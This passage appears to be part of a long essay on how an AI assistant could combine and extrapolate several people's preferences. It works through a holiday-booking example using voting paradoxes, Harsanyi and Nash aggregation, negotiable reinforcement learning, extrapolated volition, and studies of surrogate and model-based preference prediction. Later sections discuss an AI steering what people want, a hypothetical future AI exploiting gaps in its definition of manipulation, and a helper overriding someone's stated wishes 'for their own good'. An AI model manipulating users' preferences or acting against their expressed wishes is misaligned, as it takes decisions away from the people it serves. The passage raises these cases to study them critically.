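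Roth, a philosopher, argues that team reasoning works as a distinct kind of reasoning only if each player can reasonably expect the other to reason as a team without evidence for that expectation. If Jill waits for evidence that Jack will do his part, she is back to predicting what he will do and choosing her best response. Team reasoning also has trouble explaining shared intention in general. *The Autonomy Dilemma (Objection to Pacherie)*, a page of lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, presents this problem as a dilemma. If the team needs preferences of its own, separate from its members' preferences, the theory can't cover two near strangers who briefly help each other. If it doesn't, team reasoning may be no more than optimistic self-interest, which isn't enough for a shared intention.

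An assistant that books for both people doesn't have Jack and Jill's problem, because it chooses the whole combination itself, but it needs to know which combination is best for the team. This is easy in Hi-Lo because both players rank the outcomes the same way, whereas Ann and Ben rank theirs differently. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, includes a definition of a team's preference as the ranking revealed in its decisions, but that doesn't help an assistant that has to make the decision.

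### Voting on the trip or on the reasons

If there are more than two people, the assistant could hold a vote, but the result may depend on what it asks them to vote on. *Shared Agency* gives the example of three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from the airport in Chicago. They agree that they should take it if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough, and not otherwise.

| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
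|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe enough? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it quick enough? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it scenic enough? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we take it? | No | No | No | No |

Each colleague thinks the train fails one test, so all three vote against it. But they disagree about which test it fails, so for each test a majority of two to one thinks the train passes. If the group decides by its answers to the three questions, it takes a train that none of its members wants. This is called the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their result covers any rule that accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives all members equal standing, and settles each question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. When the questions are connected as they are here,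 every such rule gives incomplete or inconsistent group answers for some sets of opinions.

Pettit takes the dilemma as evidence that some groups have minds of their own. A group that consistently follows its answers to the three questions behaves rationally, and nobody could predict its conclusion from its members' conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more modest explanation, that each member may simply intend to keep the group consistent. In that case the group's rationality still comes from its members, even when its verdict doesn't match any of theirs.

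For three people leaving an airport, the assistant should follow the votes in the final row, because all three think they would be worse off taking the train. A court or a grants committee may do better to follow its answers to the separate questions, because it has to give reasons for its decisions and apply those reasons to the next case. An assistant that asked the colleagues only about safety, speed and scenery would not learn that all of them would rather take a taxi.

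### Adding up weighted scores

Votes also ignore how strongly people feel, which Ann and Ben's scores are supposed to record. The best-known argument for adding such scores together is the aggregation theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three main assumptions:

- Each person has consistent preferences over gambles as well as certain outcomes, so that their score for a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.
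- The helper choosing for them has preferences over gambles that are consistent in the same way, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the helper. If everyone prefers one option to another, the helper does too.

The helper must therefore rank options by a weighted sum of people's scores. For Ann and Ben, the sum is *w*U₁ + (1 − *w*)V₁, where U₁ and V₁ are their own-stake scores and *w* is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.

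Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a closely related result for a helper that can also choose between plans at random. A graph with Ann's score for each trip on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical shows why a weighted sum appears. Coast is at (10, 2), City at (7, 7) and Mountains at (2, 10). Tossing a coin between two trips gives the point halfway between them, and other odds give other points, so the possible lotteries fill in a solid shape. A choice is Pareto-optimal if the helper can't make one person better off without making the other worse off, and these choices lie along the shape's upper-right edge. Because the shape has no dents, a straight line can be drawn through any point on this edge with no part of the shape beyond it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

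Coast and City tie when *w* is 0.625, as found earlier, and Coast wins above that. If the choice moves from City to Mountains, Ben gains 3 and Ann loses 5, so Mountains wins when *w* is below 0.375. City wins between those two weights. Lake can't win at any weight, because both Ann and Ben prefer City.

The theorem doesn't give the value of *w*. An obvious choice, weighting Ann and Ben equally, depends on being able to compare their scores. Ben's preferences determine the order of the trips and the gambles he would accept between them, but not the size of his units. Doubling all his scores describes the same preferences, but with equal weights it raises Mountains to a total of 22 and City to 21, so Mountains wins.

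The assistant could rescale each person's scores so that their worst trip gets 0 and their best gets 1. City then wins with a total of 1.25, against 1 each for Coast and Mountains. But this assumes that the choice matters equally to both of them, and it makes the result depend on options nobody would pick. If a travel agent adds a caravan park that Ann would score at −10 and Ben at 5, Ann's scale stretches to include it, and the gap between her City and Mountains scores shrinks. Mountains now wins with 1.6, against 1.475 for City. Asking Ann and Ben how much the week matters to each of them would probably help more than rescaling, although someone still has to judge whether his "a lot" means the same as hers.

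Harsanyi's assumption about the helper is also open to challenge. If the city were fully booked, a helper with equal weights would give Coast and Mountains 12 points each. A coin toss between them would also score 12, so the helper would have no reason to prefer it to sending Ben to the coast. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a toss is better because it gives both people a chance. His view seems to fit Arbital's example, in which the helper tossed a coin when it could carry only one kind of juice.

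### Bargaining from a fallback

In 1950, five years before Harsanyi's theorem, the mathematician John Nash published a rule that does not require anyone to compare Ann's points with Ben's. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. If Ann's fallback is *d* and Ben's is *e*, the Nash bargaining solution is the option that maximises

(U₁ − d)(V₁ − e)

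among the options that leave neither of them below their fallback.

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks an option when both people would prefer another. If the two are in identical positions, it gives them equal gains. Changing the zero point or the units of either person's scores doesn't change the choice. The choice also stays the same if an option the rule didn't choose becomes unavailable. Doubling Ben's scores therefore doesn't affect the choice, since it doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged, and the caravan park doesn't affect it either.

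Suppose Ann and Ben stay at home when they can't agree, and both score that at 0. The rule then multiplies their scores, and City wins by 49 to 20 as before. Now suppose Ann could travel alone, which she would score at 6, while Ben's fallback remains 0. Mountains and Lake are ruled out, because Ann would rather travel alone than go to either with Ben.

| Trip | Ann's gain over 6 | Ben's gain over 0 | Product |
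|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| City | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Coast now wins, although neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind about any of the trips. The switch happens once Ann's fallback is worth more than 5.8 points. If Ben also has a fallback worth more than a third of a point, City wins again.

Nash's theorem, like Harsanyi's, allows lotteries between options. If Ann's fallback is 6, the solution is then a 53% chance of Coast and a 47% chance of City, which gives Ann an expected 8.6 and Ben about 4.3. Ann's fallback still moves the result in her favour, but less abruptly than when the assistant has to pick one trip.

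Should an assistant count this as what Ann and Ben want together? Ben would accept Coast if the alternative were staying at home, so it is a compromise in the ordinary sense. But Ann would also accept City, which she scores at 7 against 6 for going alone. Her fallback explains why she would turn down Mountains or Lake, but not why Ben should give up 5 points so that she can gain 3. The assistant can use fallbacks to make sure that nobody does worse than they would alone, without also treating them as leverage. That would still allow City, which has the highest total.

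An assistant might follow bargaining power because agreements have to last. Someone with a good alternative may walk away from a plan that is only slightly better, and an assistant that ignores this could leave Ben with no holiday at all. It therefore has good reason to check that Ann would really come to the city. Bargaining power matters less between friends than between companies, which may have no other reason to cooperate.

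Threats make the difficulty clearer. Suppose Ann can't travel alone but can make Ben's week at home so miserable that he would score it at −10. The product for Coast is then 10 × 12 = 120 and for City it is 7 × 17 = 119, so the formula favors Coast because Ann is willing to torment Ben. Gilbert might say that if Ben gave in, he and Ann would be jointly committed to the coast, but an assistant working for both of them shouldn't take his surrender as evidence of what they want. It would do better to set the fallbacks at what each would do if nobody made threats. Choosing the disagreement point is therefore partly a moral decision, and it becomes much harder when the parties are all of humanity.

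### When they expect different things

Ann and Ben may also disagree about what is going to happen. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows that a helper can't in general do its best for such people by applying one fixed weighted sum of their utilities to each decision. A couple who buy a household robot together or an office team sharing an assistant would have this problem.

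In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. Neither cares about the colour, but both would like the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, while splitting the cake would give each of them 20.

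A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't carry out the plan. If Alice's weight is *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets all of it when *r* is above two thirds, and Bob gets all of it when *r* is below one third. In between, the robot always splits it. At exactly one third, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could choose between them by colour, but Alice would still never get more than half. Critch and Russell prove that with any fixed weight, at least one of them expects less than 27.

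Weights fixed in advance do work if the robot uses them once, before it sees the cake, to choose a plan for every possible colour. It has to calculate Alice's expected score with her beliefs and Bob's with his. With equal weights, the plan that depends on colour then scores 27 and beats an even split. But to carry out this plan one decision at a time, the robot has to change the weights as it goes. It multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice now has nine times Bob's weight and gets the cake.

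The same calculation applies to any sequence of observations and actions. The robot judges how good an action is for each person using that person's own beliefs. Over time, it gives more weight to whoever predicted its observations better, as if settling a bet between them. If they hold the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, which is equivalent to using a sum with fixed weights.

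Desai and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world based on a frozen lake. One party wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. In a world where moves always worked, the robot first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second party had given such a run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so its weight relative to the first party's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value. In a world where moves could slip, the robot's first move slipped. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the robot went to goal 2.

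They also estimated how much reward the losing party would have expected at each point, by running 100 simulations from there under that party's beliefs. This party, which wanted goal 2, expected to do well until the robot turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. Someone in that position may want to end the arrangement, so the robot's owners need some way of holding each other to it.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one reviewer doubted that people would agree to such a scheme, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an unfair one that is Pareto-optimal. People may also be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the robot to use. Another reviewer liked that tying influence to accurate prediction discourages people from misreporting their beliefs to get their way.

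Ann and Ben could make a bet of this kind on a football match that neither cares about. Ann is 90% sure that the home team will win, and Ben is 90% sure that it won't. If the assistant promises to book Coast after a win and Mountains otherwise, each expects a score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, compared with 7 for City. They both expect to gain only because they hold opposite beliefs. If they agreed about the match, their expected scores would add up to 12, against 14 for City, and at least one of them would refuse. After the match, one gets a week worth 10 and the other a week worth 2. For two people who want to enjoy a holiday together, City looks like the better booking, even though both would have voted for the bet.

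## How far may a helper go beyond what someone asks for?

Votes, weighted sums and bargains all start from the scores Ann and Ben give now, and neither has heard about the heatwave. An assistant that has heard about it must decide how far to act on what they would want if they knew, which is difficult even when it is helping only one person.

### Fred's diamond and Fred's enemy

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A, but the diamond he wants is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him, and there are several ways to explain why. He will be disappointed when he opens it. He will look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and named A only because he guessed wrong. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

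All four explanations favour box B, but they would favour different actions if the helper could change Fred as well as the boxes. A pill that made him delighted with an empty box would prevent the disappointment and the regret without getting him a diamond.

Even when it's clear what Fred would want, the helper can act on it in several ways. It could advise him, open both boxes so he can look, or hand him box B. It could move the diamond into box A while he isn't watching. He would then get both what he asked for and what he wanted, but he would think too highly of his guessing. Or it could let him make the mistake, so that he takes more care next time.

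In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky supposes that a helper could look inside Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody, and his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he stopped believing in such beings. If he hated Steve less, he would drop the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. On this account, Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. A decent helper would refuse to kill Steve anyway, so the example is only about whether killing him would count as helping Fred.

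The helper corrects Fred's belief about the diamond and leaves his wants alone, but it has to set aside one of Steve's wants because that want conflicts with another. Extrapolation also covers what people would want after more thought or with better self-knowledge, and Arbital gives an example of each. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. A man who believes he campaigns against green shoes out of the goodness of his heart might change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions and noticed how bitter he was towards the people who wear them.

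Arbital would also give the extrapolated person somewhat more self-control, and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. The method gives a good result in Fred's case because he wishes he were kinder, but for someone who wished he were more ruthless, it could turn a passing dislike into a murder.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how much an extrapolated wish can be trusted. Two of them are spread and muddle. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow and nobody can work out whether you will. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one, but might complain indignantly if you didn't.

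Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, you would need a good deal of education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. Fred's wish to spare Steve is at medium distance, though Yudkowsky suspects that people who routinely edited their own minds would consider it as close as the wish for the diamond. At long distance, you would find the wish "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible".

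A person's wish can be easy to predict even when it concerns something they know nothing about. Suppose somebody asks Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, what an AI's code should look like. He would need years of study to answer, and different possible versions of him would probably write different programs. But he already wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

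Inconsistent preferences make helping someone harder but not impossible. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which the person picks, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could also point out that their preferences are circular and ask what they would like done about it. It wouldn't be helpful to refuse to serve them until their preferences were consistent, to choose green peppers because the helper likes them, or to give pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best.

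Yudkowsky thinks distance and spread should weaken an instruction much faster than they weaken a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far-off future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, an assistant that suspects Ann would regret a trip has reason to hold off paying a non-refundable deposit, but it would need to be much surer before booking her a trip she had never mentioned.

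### Where a friend should stop

Yudkowsky gives a much stricter rule for people helping each other. A helpful human shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should go no further. The rule is this strict because people are too unreliable at working out what others would want, and too prone to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". A politician who claims to follow Fred's true volition while Fred protests doesn't deserve to be believed. Society makes exceptions, such as letting parents decide for their children, and Yudkowsky calls them dangerous.

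Under this rule, a friend can hand Fred box B. The friend can also stop Fred from killing Steve, but must do it for Steve's sake and can't claim to be carrying out Fred's wishes.

Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule to an extremely powerful AI. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie that warns him when a wish is dangerous but grants it if he orders the genie to stop arguing. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him. Fred's insistence counts for less here because he can't understand what he is insisting on.

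But an AI can claim this exemption only if the two reasons for the rule don't apply to it. It would have to predict people's wishes much better than their friends can, and have no tendency to push them towards wishes that suit it. An assistant that books holidays also has less excuse than a genie, because a bad week in the city isn't fatal and Ann understands what a city is.

### What would someone want if they knew everything?

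Philosophers arrived at extrapolation differently, by asking what makes something good for a person. People can want something by mistake, as Fred wanted box A, so a person's good can't simply be whatever they want. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces the usual solution back to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 he considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he might do. In 1979 Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind. In 1989 David Lewis proposed that something is a value if people would want to want it after imagining it as fully as they could.

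These are full-information theories, and the simplest version of them misses people's reasons to seek information. Someone who wants to go to the cinema has good reason to look up when the film starts, but their fully informed self already knows and so doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser. On his view, a person's good is what their informed self would want them to want in their actual situation. Michael Smith later gave a similar account of what people have reason to do. The adviser model also suits a helper better. A version of Ann who knew every street in the old town would not need a map, but she would tell the real Ann to take one.

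David Sobel raised four objections to this adviser in 1994, which Muehlhauser and Williamson summarize:

- A person's outlook changes over time, and so would the outlook of their informed self. Ann's adviser at thirty and her adviser at sixty might disagree. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading off their views.
- Some lives can perhaps be judged only by living them, and living one may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life among hundreds of others may be nothing like living it.
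- This procedure might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to near-perfection might think an ordinary human life so limited that the person would be better off dead.

David Velleman had already objected to Brandt that the same facts can be presented in different ways. A statistic, a story and a photograph can all be accurate and still leave someone wanting different things, so "all the facts, vividly" doesn't pick out one set of desires. In 1995, Connie Rosati added that someone transformed by that much knowledge may become a stranger to who they were. Ann could reasonably ask why she should take advice from a fully informed version of herself whose concerns she doesn't recognize.

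The order in which people learn things may matter as well. Trott, in the online post *Alignment*, proposes telling a very capable AI to do what some chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. Commenters replied that there may be no single answer. Someone's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they trust it, and the arguments they trust affect how they judge the next ones. Different experiences also give people different values, so two equally careful extrapolations of Ann could reach different answers.

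Muehlhauser and Williamson's main reply to Sobel is that a helper needs only a method that finds the right answer reasonably often, whereas a philosopher's definition of what is good for people fails if it gives the wrong answer in even one case. They sketch such a method, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another like a parliament. The versions are then expected to disagree, and nobody has to live every life and forget it.

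The parliament has problems too. None of its members has the experience to compare every possible life, some may be mad, and if the simulations are detailed enough, they may be people to whom the AI has obligations. One commenter asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when few people think it settles conflicts of value between persons. Muehlhauser and Williamson also concede that the parliament may not solve the problem of the adviser who recommends death. In the discussion of their post, Yudkowsky suggests that this adviser goes wrong because people feel losses roughly twice as strongly as equal gains, so an ordinary life looks like a terrible loss to someone used to near-perfection. An adviser that judged the life itself, instead of its distance from the adviser's own, would see plenty worth having. He also notes that a heroin addict thinks heroin is an excellent idea,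 so he doubts that living a life is always the best way to judge it.

The discussion of Trott's post includes two replies to the worry about order. The first is that even if extrapolation can end in many places, most people might be delighted with any of them, so the AI could do very well by choosing one at random. The second is that moderate extrapolation may be stable where extreme extrapolation isn't. Different ways of imagining someone twice as clever, who thinks for ten times as long with ten times as much information, might lead to much the same wishes, even if those wishes would scatter as the improvements grew without limit. If that is right, a helper should stop extrapolating once small changes in its method begin to change the answer or, in Yudkowsky's terms, when the spread gets large.

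A deeper criticism is that there may be no fact about what a person would choose without error. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a common assumption in behavioural economics that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that psychological errors stop the person from acting on them. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when cake is at the front of the display and fruit when fruit is. An economist who wants to correct the error must say what the customer would choose without it. But the customer may have made no error in reasoning. Cake may just look nicer at the front, and then clear thinking won't show which position reveals the true preference.

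This criticism doesn't apply to Fred, whose desire for the diamond was settled before anyone began extrapolating. Many of Ann's wants may be more like the customer's. If so, the helper's method partly creates the wish it seems to discover, and the helper shares responsibility for the result.

### Informing and steering

An assistant that tells Ann about the heatwave has to choose how to do it. It could give her the forecast, show her a photograph of tourists fainting in a square, or mention how cool the lake will be. All three are honest, but they might lead her to choose different trips.

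Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence from psychology and economics that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. Stated preferences can also depend on whether people are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people tend to value what they chose more highly, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Most of this research is about surveys, shops and other people rather than AI assistants, but an assistant that talks to someone every day has many more chances to have the same effects. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to look after how people's preferences change over time, as well as whether a system satisfies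 their current ones.

It is hard to say which changes are acceptable. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, most people would say that Bob manipulated you. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that this judgement depends on tracing the action back to somebody's free will, as though that will had no causes. But every want has causes, including hormones, upbringing and what other people have said. The better an AI understood those causes, the less sense it could make of a distinction between a person's own will and outside influences on it. Whether people call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also tends to depend on whether they approve of it.

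Byrnes looks for a test that an AI could use instead, and finds a problem with each candidate.

| A helper is steering someone if | Problem |
|---|---|
| they end up wanting something they wouldn't have wanted had the helper done nothing | Telling someone a plain fact can do this |
| it pushes them away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions | Byrnes knows of no way to train a brain-like AI to care about this |
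| it chooses its words with an eye to what they will end up wanting | A good teacher works hard to change what pupils believe, and beliefs affect wants |
| it has an unusually large effect on their goals | So can good advice |
| people would judge the interaction to be a bad one | The helper's influence could gradually shift what people judge to be bad |

The test based on unlimited reflection comes closest to what people mean, because it lets a helper change someone's mind in a direction they would have taken anyway. But it has the same problems as full-information theories. If Ann's reflection could lead her to several conclusions, a clever helper could push her towards the one it preferred and truthfully say that she might have reached it by herself.

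Byrnes is worried about a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does and has strong goals of its own, and makes no claim about language models. Such an AI would exploit any gap in its definition of manipulation, so a rough definition isn't enough. For a holiday assistant, it may help a lot to check roughly whether its influence would still work if it explained fully what it was doing. Ann would still care about the forecast if the assistant said, "I'm telling you this because I think you'd rather avoid the heat." The photograph might lose its effect if the assistant admitted picking the worst one it could find. But this check would also fail against a persuader good enough to make people approve of being persuaded.

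Another approach removes the helper's reason to steer what people want. Trott's instruction refers to what the chosen person would have wanted before superhuman AI existed. Changing that person's mind today wouldn't change what they would have wanted then, so it wouldn't make the AI's task any easier. But the AI would be acting on wishes that become more out of date over time.

An AI adviser that knows its user well might keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and give advice that narrows the gap. It then has to decide what to do when those hopes change, which Lang (2025) calls the Anchoring Problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. Suppose a user who has been trying to give up meat is offered a meat dish by a host, and says they no longer see the point of being a vegetarian. They may have changed their mind, or they may just be hungry.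 If the adviser accepts every change like this, it will go along with temporary lapses, but if it always holds the user to their original values, it will treat growth as weakness.

Lang argues that the adviser should reason with the user. It should point out when their stated values, hopes and behaviour don't match, ask for a very good reason before accepting a very large change, and leave the decision to them. This prevents the adviser from quietly replacing the user's values, but it doesn't make the adviser neutral, since it still chooses which mismatches to mention. The adviser also soon becomes the genie giving insolent backtalk if it mentions them to someone who has thought the matter over and disagrees.

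### How well can anyone predict another person's wishes?

The rule for friends rests partly on the claim that people are bad at extrapolating. Nobody can test this directly at long distance, because the Fred who has studied for years doesn't exist. But researchers have tested how well people do an easier task, predicting what someone already wants.

Doctors face this problem when a patient is too ill to decide about treatment. In most American states, a relative or other surrogate then tries to make the decision the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a 2006 review of 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict those decisions. The studies asked people whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or resuscitation in imagined situations, such as a months-long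 coma after a stroke, and separately asked each person's surrogate to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, based on 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 people and their surrogates across 151 scenarios.

Shalowitz and colleagues then compared the surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise would not. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The surrogates' personal knowledge gave them no overall advantage, though they may have known something that the rule missed, since the two could have been right about different patients.

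It isn't clear that discussing a patient's wishes beforehand helps surrogates predict them. In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues describe, surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and neither did those who had discussed the patient's wishes. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% between patients and surrogates in studies that asked about hypothetical brain disease or confusion. It includes two small studies in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient's views. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), however, reports that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. A helper could easily become more confident about what someone wants without becoming more accurate.

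Software can now match or beat relatives at this task. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained three statistical models to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used only demographic data, one used the kind of information found in health records, and one added people's broader preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, with accuracy reaching 70.6%.

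Some researchers want to go further and train a language model on a patient's messages and posts, so that it can answer as the patient would. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the messages contain evidence about the patient's wishes, doctors and relatives can read it for themselves, in context. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, which at best reflects what similar people want. Whether this objection is fair depends on how much a model can infer about someone from evidence about other subjects, which researchers have now tested at scale.

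The early results looked good. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked more than 2,000 Americans over 500 questions each and had a language model predict answers it hadn't seen. The model was 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people were at matching their own earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with the model's on 164 outcomes. It scored each prediction by how close it came, so guessing 6 when someone answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scored 83%.

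| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's usual answer) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. The correlation measures how well the model told people apart, and the 500 answers raised it only a little. Peng and colleagues compare the result to the correlation between height and intelligence.

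Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can score well while capturing little about any individual. Suppose travellers on average give beaches 7 out of 10, and Ann gives them 10. Her answer is the average plus a personal difference of 3. A helper that predicts 7 for everyone will usually be fairly close, although it can't distinguish one traveller from another. In four public datasets, including the two from Peng's group and *Twin-2K-500*, this kind of prediction always beat the language models, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

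Ahn and colleagues tested whether the models did poorly because people's personal differences are mostly unpredictable noise. *Twin-2K-500* had asked some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in personal differences was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less, rather than a habit of giving high or low answers. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

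Training models on people's answers made their predictions vary more, so as a group they looked more human, but both retrained models that Ahn and colleagues examined became worse at predicting individuals. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found a related weakness when they had GPT-4 and three other older models fill in personality questionnaires for people based on their Facebook posts. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. Giving them more posts didn't reliably help.

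Newer models with better information can do much more. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study since updated with Claude Opus 5.5, an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Given the interviews and survey answers, the model correctly predicted 72.8% of people's answers to a standard social survey. With demographic facts alone, its accuracy was 60.4%, barely above the 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer. People matched their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the personal information closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and predicting people as well as their own earlier answers did.

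The model did well at predicting opinions about politics, religion and family, which people discuss in a long interview about their lives. The interviews did not improve its predictions of how people would behave in games played for real money. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their model predicted people's views on policies far better than their answers to other questions. A helper may therefore know a lot about how Ann votes and rather little about what she would do with a free afternoon. It is also likely to be most wrong about people with unusual tastes, who have the most to lose from a holiday planned for the average person.

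So far, the evidence doesn't justify a general exemption for AI from the rule for friends. An AI can predict a patient's wishes better than the patient's partner on some questions, but on many others it does worse than someone who knows only the average. These predictions are about what people want today. Predicting what they would want after years of learning would be harder, and no one could check whether the prediction was right.

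With the heatwave, the assistant can avoid most of this by informing Ann and asking what she wants, instead of predicting what she would want if she were informed. Guessing makes sense when the stakes are low and the answer is nearly certain, as with the lemonade, or when the person can't answer. Even for patients who can't, Shalowitz and colleagues suggest asking them while they are well whether they would rather leave the decision to a relative or to a statistical prediction. Some people may care more about who decides than about how often the decision is right.

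## What changes when two people's wishes are extrapolated together?

With one traveller, the assistant can report the heatwave and ask what she now wants. With two, it also has to decide whether to look for a compromise before or after giving Ann and Ben the facts, and whether to talk to them separately or let them hear each other. Depending on what it decides, they could end up in three different places.

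### Combine first or extrapolate first

The obvious procedure is to work out what each person would want if they knew the facts, and then combine the results. Vallinder's *Preferences*, an outline for a dissertation on full-information theories and very capable AI, follows this order. Ann and Ben would go to the lake, as before.

*CEV*, a LessWrong post, recommends the reverse order for humanity: settle what people want together, then extrapolate only that. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but each one's ideal universe would be hell for the others. Extrapolation brings out these ideals, so the post advises finding agreement first, while people's wishes are still similar. A commenter replied that people tend to get better at compromise, so extrapolating first might make agreement easier.

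Combining Ann's and Ben's wishes before extrapolating them can lead to a bad choice. Before they have the facts, they agree on only one comparison, that City is better than Lake. Once they have the facts, they agree that Lake is better. An assistant that extrapolated only their initial agreement, by asking what sort of city break they would want if they knew more, might find them a hotel with air conditioning. Its mistake would be to discard their scores for everything else. If it settled only the weights in advance, for example by counting Ann and Ben equally, it could add the facts later and still choose Lake.

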